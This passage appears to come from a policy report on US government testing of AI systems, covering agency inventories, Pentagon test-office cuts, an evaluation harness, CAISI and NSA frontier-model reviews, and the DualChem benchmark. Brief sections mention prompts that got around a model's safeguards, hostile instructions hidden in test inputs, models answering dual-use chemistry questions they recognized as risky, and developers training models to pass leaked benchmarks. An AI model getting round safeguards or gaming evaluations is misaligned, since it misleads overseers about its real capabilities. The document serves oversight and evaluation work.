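Staff cuts strengthen that reason. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of a lack of resources. He would instead limit what AI agents are permitted to do and monitor them continuously (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That may be a sensible way to protect a network, but it cannot support a claim that a system is low-risk because a person checks its output. Rojas was speaking for one part of one department, and an official from Customs and Border Protection at the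 same event favored human review. Still, an agency that uses OPM's argument ought to show that it has reviewers with enough time to do the work.

### What the inspectors general found

Two inspector general reports in September 2026 looked beyond the inventories. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), managers and data scientists said they had checked the quality of the data in their AI systems. But the inspector general for tax administration examined five cases and found testing documentation for only one, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

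If the staff's account is right, they did the checks but didn't document them. Without records, nobody can repeat a check after the model changes, and another agency can't borrow the method or judge the result. IRS officials conceded that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but said they had not made documentation a priority. The agency also promised to finish impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November, seven months after the deadline.

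Much of this work was also out of public view. In March, GAO reported that the IRS had 126 active AI uses as of June 2025. The public inventory left out 65 of them, about half, because they were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research.

Unlike the IRS, the Small Business Administration had done neither the work nor the paperwork. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's AI governance board had never met and that it had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Its April count of zero was therefore weak evidence that it had none.

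The inspector general found one likely candidate for the high-impact label, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the agency's inventory. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot with the data company Palantir in January. Managers said the use did not qualify as high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. M-25-21 lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among high-impact uses, provided that the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The managers may have meant that an investigator would decide each case, but the agency had no process for making that judgment and no record of it, so nobody outside could tell. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

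### Did the deadline stop anything?

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems, Labor said it had paused or ended any that fell short, and NASA said it had removed uses that didn't meet the requirements. By July, ICE had retired the résumé tool and "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE did not say why, so the deadline may not have been the reason.

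It also made more information public. In July, ICE revealed that it had been using a translation tool for immigration interviews since June 2025. Bowman praised the new entry's account of the risks and safeguards, but pointed out that the public had gone a year without knowing about the tool. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, the only such change in DHS's update. The words "in progress" in a public file showed that ICE was scoring job applicants with a tool it had not finished testing, which few people would otherwise have known.

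It is harder to show that the deadline improved testing. Veterans Affairs filled in its answers for 90 systems, but it may have done much of the work earlier. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the department's 2024 inventory described its safeguards in more detail than the 2025 version. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the process should not become "a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". That criticism applies more to the deleted answers and unexplained labels than to the withdrawn systems, because agencies lost the use of those systems.

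The likely advantage of a mandate over voluntary borrowing is that a failed test has consequences, but M-25-21 delivers only part of that advantage. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it has not carried out the minimum practices. Once it has tested the system, it must have a plan to discontinue use if performance is not "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate. None of the agencies that withdrew systems has publicly cited a failed test.

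If ICE had finished its tests and found that the résumé tool rejected one in five good candidates, an official could have judged that rate acceptable, signed the assessment and kept the tool. The inventory would have shown only that testing was complete. OMB could make such decisions visible by adding questions to the form about what error rate the agency found and what rate it had decided beforehand would be too high.

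## Testing rules for defense and intelligence agencies

OMB's 2024 memo on civilian AI, M-24-10, did not cover national security systems. That October, the Biden White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) to cover them. The framework draws on M-24-10, citing it repeatedly and reusing part of OMB's list of risky uses. President Trump withdrew the framework in June 2026. By then the Defense Department had also cut its independent test office and started to treat testing as one of the things slowing AI down.

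### The framework beside the civilian rules

| | Civilian rules (M-24-10) | National security framework |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No general list | Nine |
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI, with extra rules for AI that affects federal personnel |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | In "a realistic context" |
| Later testing | At least once a year and after major changes | "Regularly" |
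| Waivers | Chief AI officer, in writing | Same, for up to a year at a time |
| People affected by rights-impacting or high-impact AI | Notice of adverse decisions, an appeal, and often a way to opt out | Notice and an appeal for federal personnel only |
| Public reporting | Yearly inventory, with summaries of waivers | Yearly count of waivers, while the inventory goes to the president's national security adviser |

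Under the bans, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Some bans were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but only after rigorous testing and with trained people responsible for the estimate.

The definition of high-impact AI used the same "principal basis" test as the civilian rules but also counted risks to national security. Agencies had to presume the definition covered certain uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist. They also had to presume it covered the purposes on OMB's list, but only if the use took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. A diagnostic tool for patients at a base in Texas therefore counted as high-impact automatically. The same tool used on foreign patients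 overseas did not, though an official could still decide it met the general definition.

Before using a high-impact system, staff had to assess whether AI suited the task better than the alternatives. They also had to confirm that the system worked as intended and that its risks were under control, though the White House did not set a threshold for passing. If staff could not confirm both, the agency "should not use" the system.

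Secrecy explains some of the omissions. An inventory of an intelligence agency's AI tools could show a foreign government what the agency looks for, and a spy who learned that software had flagged him might destroy the evidence. But secrecy doesn't explain why a yearly retest became a "regular" one, since an agency can retest a system without revealing it. It also doesn't explain why agencies needed an independent review only "to the extent practicable", when the framework suggested using the agency's own officials as reviewers.

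Secrecy is also a weak explanation for the missing appeals. The rules called for agencies to notify federal employees when AI informed a decision against them, even one about access to classified information, and to let them dispute it where practicable. An agency that can do this for an employee who loses a clearance could probably do something similar for a traveler it turns away at the border, who already knows about the refusal. The yearly count of waivers could also have identified the waived practices without naming any system.

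### What replaced the framework

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but Biden's staff wrote the framework to carry out his memorandum, so "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. Agencies' own rules based on the framework may have stayed in effect longer, because NSPM-11 tells agencies to revise their policies after new guidance arrives.

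The Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director had until September 3 to issue that guidance. They were to keep it as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, OMB's current memo for civilian agencies. The committee adapted NIST's security controls for national security systems after 2009, and Trump re-established it in June (Edwards 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

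The Defense Department (through the NSA's director) and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard testing methods to White House officials a month later, by October 3. They had to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so the public may never learn which tests these agencies must run.

In NSPM-11, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The memorandum still calls for rigorous testing of security and function, and it forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. It drops most of the nine specific bans, including those on casualty estimates and on detecting people's emotions, though other laws and policies may restrict some of these uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.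 How fair this criticism is depends on the replacement guidance and on a classified annex, which was also due in September.

### Developmental and operational tests

The Defense Department's testing practice grew out of weapons testing, not the framework or NSPM-11, and has two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a design meets its technical specifications. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat.

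Suppose the Army wants software that spots enemy trucks in drone video. The contract requires it to find 90% of trucks, and it finds 95% of the 1,000 trucks in the engineers' test clips. Then a tired crew flies the drone in the rain while another unit jams the radio link. The software still finds most of the trucks, but it raises so many false alarms that the crew turns it off. The engineers' figure was correct, but a commander who saw only that figure would have bought software that the crew wouldn't use.

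A program manager whose career depends on a weapon has reasons not to look hard for its flaws. In 1983 Congress created an independent office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee operational tests and report to the defense secretary and Congress. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* traces the decision to weapons that had failed, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat with deadly results.

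The military services still do most of the testing themselves. William LaPlante, a former head of weapons buying at the Defense Department, doubts that the Air Force's own test center has the clout to get problems fixed. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the independent office gets attention because the press and Congress read its annual report.

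### When the software changes after the test

The truck-spotting software that passes its tests in March may be running a different model by June, whereas a rifle would be much the same. An update can change which trucks the software misses without changing its score. If the old version missed 5% of trucks, nearly all of them in snow, and the new one misses 5%, nearly all of them under trees, the update has made the software worse for a unit fighting in a forest. If software keeps learning in the field, there is no fixed version to approve.

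A system's performance can also get worse when its software hasn't changed, for example because the enemy repaints its trucks. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing systems after deployment to catch this, but concedes that there is no agreement on how often to test.

The department's procedures are poorly suited to such products. In December 2025, GAO recommended 13 changes to the department's testing policies, including involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and getting continual feedback from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to a letter from members of the two armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

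The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offers a responsible AI toolkit that buyers can use to set requirements, though a program manager can ignore a toolkit more easily than a critical report to Congress. In February 2024 the office began a pilot with Scale AI to develop ways of evaluating language models for defense, and it later planned to turn the results of its medical red teaming exercise into reusable test data. The Federation of American Scientists considers these pilots too narrow and too dependent on vendors. It argues that the department still lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

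### The cut to the independent test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). On that count it lost about three-quarters of its posts. Early news stories put the cut at just over half because a defense official had counted only 94 staff, 82 of them civilians (The Washington Times, 2025). The office later regained some posts and had 45 civilian posts in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber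 unit had nine of its 10 posts back by then, but the land warfare unit had only five of 19.

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The duplication argument has some merit, since the services run their own operational tests and GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But an independent check will always look redundant on an organization chart, because its purpose is to review work someone else has already done. The lawmakers who wrote in August said the department had still given them no analysis to justify the cut.

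GAO found that the office could no longer oversee testing as widely or as deeply. Its list of programs shrank from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or been canceled. Even so, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had been assigned to oversee weapons outside their expertise. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months.

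The cut also affected AI more directly, because one of the two directorates that the office abolished handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons, and its staff feared that the military services would use the route to avoid operational tests. By law, the office must oversee major programs, generally those above certain cost thresholds, and a subscription to a commercial chatbot probably falls well below those thresholds.

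GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Such a case would be hard to find because the office that used to document shortfalls has shrunk. By July 31, 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, and the lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them.

### Testing as a "blocker"

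Hegseth went further in the AI strategy of January 9, 2026, issued under the department's other name, the Department of War (2026). It lists "test and evaluation and certification" and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board cannot cancel an operational test that Congress requires, but it can waive most guidance on testing AI.

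The strategy also requires the AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". It justifies this by describing military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Models do improve quickly, and a unit that waits a year for a perfect evaluation spends that year with a worse tool or none.

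Thirty days is short for a realistic test, though. Suppose testers want to show, with 95% confidence, that a planning assistant makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1% of staff exercises. They need about 300 exercises without a serious mistake, which takes the full 30 days at ten exercises a day. If the assistant makes one serious mistake, they need more than 470 exercises in total and miss the deadline. Getting early access from the vendor or running more exercises at once would help, but both need planning and staff.

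Hegseth's strategy still calls for testing, through "continuous field experimentation" in which troops try new tools and report back within days. This has an advantage over laboratory tests because the users and the work are real, but people report only the failures they notice. An officer will complain if the assistant crashes, but may never find out that it left a minefield out of a summary. The strategy also orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, so the department is willing to make vendors pass a test when its leaders care about the result.

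Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had made a broader objection in 2025, after the department awarded contracts to four developers of commercial models. Khlaaf argued that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than those awards allowed, and that the models would probably not meet the normal thresholds for critical military systems. This objection may well hold for choosing targets, but it is less persuasive for drafting routine emails, and the strategy covers both uses.

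### Common software for running tests

Officials need a faster way to test new models if those models must arrive within a month. On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that gives any AI model a set of tasks and scores its answers. The two offices wanted a harness that many programs could share and a method for writing benchmarks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026).

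An intelligence agency that wants a model to summarize reports about ships in a port would first decide which abilities matter and split them into tasks small enough to score, such as naming each ship or noticing that two reports disagree. Its staff would then collect, say, 500 reports and write an answer key and scoring rules, perhaps with a point for each correct fact and a penalty for each invented one. They would also need a baseline, because a score of 80 means little by itself. Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, reports that the baselines should come from open models.

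The harness's interface then converts each task into the format that each vendor's model expects, so that every model gets the same questions. Its execution engine sends the tasks and records the answers. It can repeat the run with a failing network connection, or with hostile instructions hidden in the reports. Software scores whatever it can check against the key. Experts judge the rest and compare analysts working alone, the model working alone and the two together. The harness then produces a report for the official who must decide. When the vendor releases a new model, the staff can run everything again, perhaps overnight.

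The two offices wanted software that would run on unclassified and classified networks, including computers with no outside connection. An agency often cannot share its secret test questions, but it could share this software, and another agency could load secret questions of its own.

It is less clear that agencies should share the benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a shared repository that would let the department follow models over time, reuse tests in similar situations and screen out weak products before it signs a contract. Officials from civilian agencies would help run it, so their methods could reach the military without an order. Without shared tests, ten commands might each pay to write nearly the same benchmark, and a vendor could quote whichever result looked best.

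A single score can hide important differences between models. Suppose model A scores 95 for translation and 60 for assessing bomb damage, while model B scores 80 for both. B wins on a simple average, 80 to 77.5, but A wins if translation counts for more than about 57% of the total. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which model wins. A unit that only assesses bomb damage should choose B regardless of the total.

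The federation would probably agree, since it also wants tests for particular regions and missions, which it prefers to broad commercial measures. In one program it cites, AI flew combat aircraft while test pilots stood ready to take over. The pilots often took over too early because they distrusted the AI's unfamiliar tactics. A benchmark of the AI's flying would not have shown this, and a different group of pilots might have behaved differently. It makes sense for agencies to share the software, the report format and a core of common tasks, then add tasks and set a pass mark for each mission.

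*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the solicitation asks for benchmarks that define a good score and for results that decision makers can act on. That leaves open what to do when a new model scores badly on a mission's benchmark two weeks after its release. The January strategy makes fast deployment a primary criterion for buying models but has no rule for when a bad score should outweigh it.

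## Tests of frontier models, from Commerce to the NSA

Military units test commercial models to decide whether to use them. Other officials test the most capable models, known as frontier models, to find out whether they could help somebody attack the country. They try to run these tests before the public gets access. Until mid-2026, CAISI led this testing and published some of the results. President Trump then assigned the NSA, an intelligence agency, to judge when a model is dangerously good at hacking, and he made that test secret.

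### How CAISI tests a model before release

CAISI can't require companies to provide their models, so it depends on agreements with them. Under early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST could get major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

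Companies often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. Most chatbots refuse to help someone break into a hospital's network. A tester who gets that refusal learns that the safeguard worked, but not what the model could have done without it.

The public version of a model might complete two of 50 hacking tasks and refuse most of the others, while the version without safeguards completes 40. A tester who had only the public version would report a success rate of 4%, although the model is capable of 80%. That mistake would be dangerous because safeguards can fail, as they did in GAO's covert test, and someone who stole a copy of the model might be able to remove them.

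Officials also need to know what an attacker could already do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends measuring how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. If a hacker with older software could finish 35 of the 50 tasks, the new model adds five. If the hacker could finish only five, it adds 35, which is a much stronger reason to ask for a delay. A model that adds no tasks may still be dangerous if it does in an hour what used to take a month, so the guide also counts changes in speed, scale and the expertise an attacker needs.

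CAISI shares information with the company, which can then change the model. No rule blocks a release, so a company that disliked the findings could release the model anyway, though it would know that officials had seen the problem.

CAISI was never completely open. The Congressional Research Service points out that the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The May agreements allow testing in classified settings. But CAISI published some reports, which an agency choosing between models could read without a security clearance. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits CAISI with a leading role in showing the public how the best Chinese models compare with American ones.

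### Pooling experts through TRAINS

To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a chemical weapon, CAISI needs a chemist who knows which steps are hard. For other dangers it needs a nuclear physicist or somebody who understands power grids, and few agencies employ all three.

In November 2024 the center set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring them together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Defense Department's AI office, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. DHS also joined, along with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By May 2026, people from more than 10 agencies were taking part. The members' job is to jointly develop new tests and assess risks, and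 to run red teaming exercises.

Most of the transfers described so far involved a document or a product, but TRAINS brings other agencies' staff into CAISI's testing work. A weapons chemist can tell CAISI's testers when an alarming answer omits the critical step, and can learn from them how to draw out a model's full ability and take that knowledge back to their own agency. But CAISI loses the chemist's expertise when the chemist leaves, and membership in TRAINS doesn't give anyone the power to delay a model's release.

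There is little public evidence of which methods the members brought back to their own agencies. NIST's two announcements list the agencies and their tasks but don't mention any test that one agency borrowed from another. The NSA had been a member for more than eighteen months when Trump put its director in charge of the hacking threshold. Its staff may have copied CAISI's methods or ignored them, and outsiders can't compare the two agencies' methods because the NSA's benchmark is secret.

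### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its section on frontier models covers only their "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It leaves out the chemical, biological and nuclear risks on TRAINS's list.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three officials 60 days to design the process: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult several others, including NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

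These officials had to create a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department, a list that includes nobody from NIST.

It is not quite clear what the NSA's director determines. The phrase comes right after the wording on setting the threshold, so it may apply only to the threshold. Under a later clause, companies work out with "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies. However, Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both take the director to have the final say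 on individual models as well.

A company that suspects its new model is above the threshold can ask the government to check. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. A bank with early access could look for security flaws in its own systems before attackers had the model.

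The company can decline at every step. The relevant section of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer officials just a week. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might stay out, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

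| Part of the method | CAISI's tests | Process under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Several national security risks, including hacking and weapons | Hacking ability only |
| Procedure | Partly public, through reports on some models | Classified |
| Access | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| People | CAISI's staff, with experts from TRAINS | The NSA, Treasury and CISA, with others consulted |
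| Consequence | The company may improve the model | Trusted partners may get the model first |

Neither process gives the government the power to stop a release, but by June 13 it had used a separate power, export controls, on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said it would disable both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials worried about prompts that could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Ramkumar knew of no earlier case in which the government had told a leading AI company to shut off its models.

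The controls also appear to have affected the government's own testers, judging by the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The Commerce Department cleared the way for both models to return about two and a half weeks after the shutdown, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

The shutdown was a more serious consequence than anything CAISI could impose. But officials have not publicly tied it to a score on any benchmark, and the classified benchmark wasn't due until August. Other companies may have concluded that joining a voluntary review is safer than refusing.

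### The public reports stop

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* and *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) repeated the Journal's account without independently confirming it.

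On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST has continued to publish guidance, including its draft guide to evaluating uplift, so the halt seems to apply more to findings about particular models than to methods.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, then resigned in July after three months in the job, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

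In early August an unnamed White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Lawmakers were already criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September the White House still had not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

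People who sued for information about the testing had little success. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a nonprofit's suit in Washington over a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Information saw the office's refusal letter to the nonprofit, so the refusal is better documented than the June instruction.

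ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, describes how weak CAISI had become. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader, so NIST's head was filling in. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, which gives some support to the Journal's account of the June instruction.

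According to two anonymous former officials cited in the same story, the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center attention and money. Both could happen, since a larger budget would also give the center more to lose by publishing an unwelcome result.

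On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The article cites no source for these claims, not even an anonymous one. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeats them but notes that The Next Web had not independently verified them.

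If VandeHei is right, some models have failed a government test and there were consequences, which is more than the withdrawals by civilian agencies have shown. But the order creates no power to reject a model, so it matters what "rejected" means here. Officials may have persuaded a company to wait or threatened it with export controls, or VandeHei may be counting the two Anthropic models from June.

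### What the NSA can do that CAISI can't

The main argument for giving the NSA this work is that it knows more about hacking. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to red-team top models and handle an encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work on the compound that houses its headquarters, some with highly classified tools. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's entire budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

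"Only" is probably too strong. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the Energy Department's laboratories know far more than the NSA about nuclear weapons. But the argument is persuasive for hacking, because the NSA's specialists know attacks that a small civilian office has never seen. If those attacks are secret, only people with clearances can design a test based on them.

Some findings are also dangerous to announce. VandeHei reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all three did.

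OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that there was no immediate threat. Announcing the weaknesses in July might have told attackers where to look. Keeping them secret gave the government and the companies more time, but it left everyone else with less time to prepare. A hospital, for example, could not start replacing its encryption in response to weaknesses it didn't know about, and the NSA did not warn the public until the start of December.

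### Why testers keep their questions private

A chemistry benchmark called DualChem illustrates a different reason for secrecy. Scale AI, which builds tests of AI models, released it on October 28, 2026, as the first product of a research agreement it signed with CAISI in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

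DualChem has 600 questions, written by chemists and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level expertise. Each is a question that either an honest researcher or a poisoner might ask a chatbot. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that about 30 frontier models answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

Scale also measured uplift. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks working alone and about 48% with a model's help. The gain of 16 percentage points is large, but because these people already knew some chemistry, it doesn't show how much a model would help someone who had never been in a laboratory. That person might gain more or might not understand the answers.

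The scores measure ability only if the questions are new to the models. Suppose 200 of the 600 questions had leaked onto the internet and a model of average ability had memorized the answers in training. It would get those 200 right and half of the remaining 400, for a total of 400 out of 600, or 67%. The best models got the same score, so testers would think this model much more capable than it was.

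Leaked questions could also make a dangerous model look safe. Scale found that models often recognized a question as possibly dual-use and answered it anyway. A developer who had the 600 questions could train a model to refuse them, and the model might still answer other dangerous questions. Companies could also have a motive to cheat on the NSA's benchmark, since a model that scores below the threshold can go to customers without the month of government access. Keeping the questions private makes such cheating much harder.

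An evaluator can keep its test questions private and still publish the results. Scale did this with DualChem, much as NIST does with its face recognition tests. The public learned how the models performed from a company that sells evaluations, at a time when CAISI had stopped reporting on them. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build more such tests across government.

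Hacking tests may need more secrecy than chemistry questions do. Hickok, who opposes the classified process, accepts that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. Foreign spies would also learn from a published list of models above the threshold which ones were most worth stealing. These are good reasons to classify the tasks and perhaps some of the scores, but weaker reasons to hide the number of tasks, how often testers repeat them or who checks the marking.

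### What outsiders and other agencies lose

Even competent testers make mistakes that somebody else would notice. If the threshold is 30 tasks out of 50, a model that completes 52% of such tasks in the long run will still reach it by luck about one time in six. The NSA's statisticians presumably know this and run the test more than once. But a benchmark may contain a broken task that no model could finish, or an answer key that marks a working attack as a failure. Because the State Department let GAO's auditors look, they discovered how many computers the department's security scans had missed.

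The order has no such provision. Hickok notes that it gives GAO no role and does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Smaller companies, academics and journalists can't learn what the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. Participating developers will presumably learn their own scores, but their staff without clearances may not, even if they built the model.

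Civilian agencies could be in the same position. The order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not mention agencies that want to use the models. Another section directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models for cyber defense, where appropriate. A hospital could therefore receive a model because the model is very good at hacking, but not receive the test results that show what it might do on the hospital's network.

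The food assistance agency would learn little from the NSA's results anyway, because a hacking score can't show whether its chatbot turns away eligible families. CAISI's public reports were more useful to such an agency, at least when they described security weaknesses in a model it was thinking of buying. The agency can still run its own tests, but it has lost a free source of evidence.

CAISI collaborates with US allies, but Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify an AI system for their use.

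The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency has the expertise to catch an error. The director could raise the threshold if too many models crossed it, without the public ever knowing.

This is more troubling because the NSA also collects foreign intelligence. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers is a danger to the country but also a possible tool for the agency, which may be tempted to keep the model's abilities quiet while using them. NIST would not face the same temptation because it does no spying. There is no evidence that this conflict has affected a decision.

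### Who could check the testers

Outside checks on the companies are coming sooner than checks on the government. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

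The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors to check the NSA's part of the testing. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, are laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They have experience with AI and computer security, and they already have the secure buildings needed to see the classified material. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision, much as an agency official does after reading a FedRAMP assessment.

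Unlike FedRAMP's assessors, these research centers do not rely on funding from the companies they would review, and their contracts restrict outside work. But they get much of their income from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold is wrong. The arrangement would be more convincing if the assessors also reported to Congress or GAO.

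Outside assessment would also take time, as the federation concedes. If access is limited to 30 days, giving an assessor a week could leave only three weeks for testing. The assessors could avoid most of this delay by reviewing the benchmark before any company brings in a model. They would look for broken tasks, check the answer key and rerun the test on an older model to see whether they got the same score. They would then need to examine individual decisions only when a model fell close to the threshold or a company disputed the result.

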